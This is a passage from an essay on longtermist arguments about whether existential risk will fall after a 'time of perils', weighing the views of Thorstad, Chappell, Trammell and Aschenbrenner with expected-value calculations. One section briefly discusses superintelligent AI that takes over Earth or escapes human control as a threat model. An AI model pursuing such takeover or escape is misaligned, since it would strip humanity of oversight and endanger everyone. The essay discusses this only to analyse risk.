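The formula also leaves out the cases between near-perfect safety and permanent danger. If risk falls from 20% to 0.2% per century, or two orders of magnitude, the cut is worth 5,000 lives. A fall of four orders makes it worth 500,000, and a fall of five makes it worth 5 million. So how far risk must fall depends on what one wants to show. Thorstad's usual figure of four or five orders of magnitude is about right for astronomical value, but a smaller fall can still make a project look much better than it does if risk stays at 20%.

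Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, built a model in which risk can follow any path from year to year. In one example, the universe lasts 10,000 years, and risk is 0.2229% per year for the first century, which adds up to 20%, and 0.01% per year after that. Halving the risk for the first five years then adds about 29 years to humanity's expected survival, compared with about two and a half years if risk stayed at its starting level. The later fall in risk therefore makes the action roughly eleven times as valuable, which is a large gain but far less than a factor of a million.

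Low-risk hypotheses dominate these averages, much as the lowest plausible discount rate largely determines how the very long run is discounted in a result by the climate economist Martin Weitzman. The forum discussion *The discount rate is not zero* cites this result. Gollier, another economist, pointed out that it depends on averaging present values rather than future ones. That choice doesn't arise for extinction risk, because the overall chance of survival is the average of the chances under each hypothesis, weighted by credence.

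### What might bring risk down

Ord's example of the nautilus, in his comments on Thorstad's paper, shows that natural extinction rates can be very low. But the nautilus's record is little evidence about the human-made dangers that worry most longtermists. Even for natural dangers, humanity's own record supports a weaker claim. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) cites an estimate that the annual risk of human extinction from natural catastrophes is below one in 870,000. If the true rate were at that limit, and every human-made danger vanished after this century, Bostrom's cut would be worth about 87,000 lives.

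Technology could lower both kinds of risk. In a 2022 comment reproduced in the EA Forum's *Time of perils* entry, the researcher Carl Shulman gave seven reasons to think that risk will approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters. Cheap detection, barriers and sterilization would stop engineered diseases, and advanced technology would shield neutral countries from nuclear winter. Local production would allow supply chains to be rebuilt after a shock, and space colonies would survive a disaster on Earth. AI that shares human aims would block AI that doesn't. Finally, advanced technology could keep a policy in force almost indefinitely. For instance, AI police systems could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

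Thorstad replies that space settlement protects people mainly from the smaller risks. Ord puts natural existential risk over the next century at one in 10,000, against one in six for all sources. A colony on Mars would survive an asteroid that hit Earth, but Thorstad doubts that it would stop a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over Earth, or a group determined to spread a pathogen to every settlement. He accepts that people scattered across many star systems might have years of warning before a disaster reached them. But such settlement is many millennia away, and the table shows how little the later safety is worth if risk stays at 20% until then.

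Thorstad is just as doubtful that humanity will grow wise enough to make itself safe. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad notes that at least two countries already contain over 15% of the world's population, and many others at least 5%. Merging such a country into a world government would multiply the number of people whose safety its leaders consider by at most twenty. Even if their concern for safety grew in proportion, it would grow by a much smaller factor than the one by which longtermists need risk to fall.

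Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason for a fall, one that doesn't depend on better character. In their model, technology A sets the most that society could consume, and society chooses a fraction x of that maximum. The annual risk is proportional to

$$A^{\alpha} x^{\beta}, \quad \beta > \alpha > 0, \quad \beta > 1$$

so new technology always raises risk unless society gives something up. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they become willing to pay more for safety. Risk may first rise and then fall. If the appeal of extra consumption fades fast enough, a planner who discounts the future at any rate will cut risk so quickly that humanity has some chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making.

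For example, if α is 1 and β is 2, and technology improves sixteenfold while society consumes an eighth of what it could, consumption doubles and risk falls to a quarter. If that pattern continues and technology improves by 2% a year, risk halves every 70 years. If risk were 20% this century, the risk over all later centuries combined would be only about 12%. But by the time annual risk had fallen 100,000-fold, nearly 1,200 years from now, society would be consuming one part in 30 million of what it could, though still about 300 times as much as today.

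Thorstad called Aschenbrenner's early version of this work one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but objected that it treated consumption as the cause of risk, when most people who fear extinction blame technology. The 2024 model lets technology raise risk directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that it withstands his criticism. His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the model has a single planner who chooses well, while the real world has many governments, each of which would prefer that the others pay for safety. Thorstad adds that research into safety can itself be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it.

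### Whether the danger from AI would pass

Many longtermists think superintelligent AI is both the largest present danger and the most likely source of lasting safety. In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Matthew Rendall follows Owen Cotton-Barratt in treating it as a transition risk, a risk people face once, while passing through a change. Nuclear war is a state risk, which lasts as long as the weapons do. If humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence, that danger may be over. Rendall adds that a benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over all rivals might suppress the other existential risks too. He also thinks superintelligence may be impossible, in which case nobody will ever face that risk.

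A transition risk is easy to misread when it is stated per century. Suppose that the arrival of superintelligence carries a single 50% risk of extinction and that nothing else threatens humanity. The chance that it arrives is one in three this century, one in four in the next if it hasn't come by then, then one in five, and so on. The period risk is then about 17% this century, 10% in the next, 1.3% in the tenth and 0.02% in the hundredth. Humanity has a 50% chance of surviving forever, even though there is no date by which the danger is certain to have ended. A project that makes an arrival this century safer also keeps its full value, because whenever it prevents extinction, superintelligence has already arrived and no further risk remains.

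Rendall admits that some risk may persist unless a benign system gains that permanent advantage. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power a superintelligence would give people, rather than its escape from control. People could then easily make other dangerous technologies. If he is right, humanity could build an obedient superintelligence and still face a state risk for as long as people could misuse it.

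A series of transitions may never end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss a model in which each new technology is like another pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. If humanity keeps inventing things that each carry a similar risk, the next invention would be just as dangerous even if people survived superintelligence, and it would be fair to describe the risk as constant. Risk falls only if later inventions are safer, or if something learned or built in an earlier transition protects people during later ones.

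Thorstad's published case against the time of perils doesn't settle this. He sets aside the argument that AI could end the danger in a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, saying it raises too many conceptual and empirical questions for one paper. He doubts the singularity hypothesis, which holds that AI's abilities will grow at an accelerating rate until they far exceed human ones, and he explained why on the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025. But a superintelligence that arrived more gradually could still be a transition risk.

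### Who has to argue for the probability

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that Thorstad needs to show much more than that the time of perils hypothesis is unlikely. Even if little is at stake under a model that deserves 99% credence, a rival model that deserves 1% can supply nearly all the expected value. Chappell allows one exception, where an equally credible possibility of loss cancels the gain. He objects to the abstract of an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, which called the hypothesis "probably false" and concluded that high risk may count against the view that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. By the formula above, even a 1% probability that the hypothesis is true is worth a million lives.

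Anyone certain that risk will stay high, say at 50% per century, must also accept that humanity has about one chance in 10^3000 of lasting a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species. Few people would accept such extreme odds on any question about the distant future.

Toby Crisford, commenting on Chappell's post, first thought that either side could look overconfident, depending on the question. Someone who gives the time of perils a 10% chance seems modest beside someone who gives it 10^-20. But if both are asked how likely humanity is to go extinct in the fiftieth century, assuming it survives until then, the skeptic can say one in a thousand, while the believer in lasting safety has to give a minuscule number. Chappell replied that the believer could also say one in a thousand, and let risk halve in each century after that. Crisford pointed out that the risk would then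 be about 10^-18 by the hundredth century, which again looks overconfident.

He then withdrew the objection, because risk doesn't need to fall nearly so fast. If risk in the Nth century is 1/(N + 1), so 50%, then 33%, then 25%, humanity survives N centuries with probability 1/(N + 1), and the number of centuries it can expect is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4} + \dots$$

This sum grows without limit, even though extinction is eventually certain. Someone who thought risk was constant but considered every level from 0% to 100% equally likely would get the same odds, because each century survived is evidence that the level is low.

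Crisford may have conceded too much, because the sum grows very slowly. Over Bostrom's ten million centuries it reaches only 15.7, and a cut of 10^-8 in the first century's risk is worth about 310 lives. The starting level makes a great difference, however. If risk is 20% this century, 10% in the next, 2% in the tenth and 0.2% in the hundredth, always 20% divided by the number of the century, the same cut is worth about 5 million lives. Risk on that path takes 10,000 centuries to fall by four orders of magnitude, so the fall doesn't have to be quick if it is steady. (Thorstad, replying to comments on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum post of his from 2022, wrote that any real chance of escaping extinction forever usually requires risk to decay exponentially or faster. A risk of 1/(N + 1)² in the Nth century is enough for a 50% chance.)

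Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, accuses both Chappell and Bentham's Bulldog of assigning probabilities that help their case to strong claims, without offering new evidence. Bentham's Bulldog, for example, gives a 0.01% chance to a future of 10^52 happy people, which makes even a 10^-20 cut in extinction risk worth 10^28 lives. Thorstad responds that anyone can name a scenario with enormous stakes. In his parody, the "time of carols", everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give that a probability below 10^-100. Most specific claims about the far future must be very improbable, since they exclude one another.

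He then divides the time of perils hypothesis into four claims: risk is startlingly high now, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude, and it will stay low without exception for a million or a billion years. He finds it far from obvious that we should give all four together a probability near 1%, or even near 10^-5 or 10^-15. In the formula for Bostrom's cut, those probabilities give about a million, 1,050 and 50 lives, respectively.

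Requiring all four parts makes the hypothesis less likely than it needs to be. The value of an absolute cut depends only on later risk, so present risk doesn't have to be high. Chappell himself leans towards a risk of about 1% for this century in *X-risk agnosticism*. Later centuries don't all have to be safe either, since one at 20% risk would remove only a fifth of the value of the centuries after it. Thorstad's target is the combination of high present risk with astronomical value, which many longtermists do defend, but a cut in risk can be valuable even if some of the four parts are false.

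In the comments on Thorstad's post, Chappell replies that he was explaining how expected value works and had not tried to persuade anyone who thinks the probability is negligible. He finds the time of perils far more credible than the time of carols, and cites Shulman's reasons. He also rejects the idea that Thorstad's priors should stand until somebody refutes them. He says Thorstad's low probabilities seem to be extreme claims themselves, and he thinks each side should offer the other some argument. Another commenter, David Mathers, adds that Thorstad's parody overlooks a difference between the two scenarios. People generally want to stay alive and may keep working towards safety for as long as there are people, whereas nobody has a lasting wish to force carols on everyone.

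Commenters on the 2022 post had already tried to settle the priors without a detailed account of technology. One argued that if risk was low for most of history and is high now, a return to low risk is no stranger than permanently high risk. Another replied that only a quick return to very low risk would help longtermists, and that steady trends, sudden jumps and regular swings all favor continued danger. The first commenter conceded that such reasoning might lower the probability of such a return to between 10% and 0.1%, but not to one in 100,000. On Bostrom's figures, that range is worth between 100,000 and 10 million lives. Rendall's estimate, 5–10% for anything that secures long-term survival, falls near the top of the range. When a reader asked why he hadn't chosen 0.5% or 50%, he called it a subjective judgment, though he felt confident that 0.5% was too low. Thorstad wants longtermists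 to supply an argument for this kind of judgment.

Thorstad also worries that longtermists appeal to small probabilities too often. They do so here and also when they defend huge future populations, and when they reply to people who reject expected value or who put other duties first. His planned book, *Beyond Longtermism*, relies on several moderate objections that together reduce the estimated value by many orders of magnitude, rather than on one that refutes the view. On Bostrom's conservative figures, the most hopeful estimate of the value of a cut in risk is 2 million times the value at a constant 20% risk. Giving 1% credence to lasting safety divides the hopeful estimate by 100. Two more discounts of that size would leave the cut worth about 150 lives. Larger estimates of the future population leave more value after these discounts, but they also need an argument for the probability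 that so many people will ever live.
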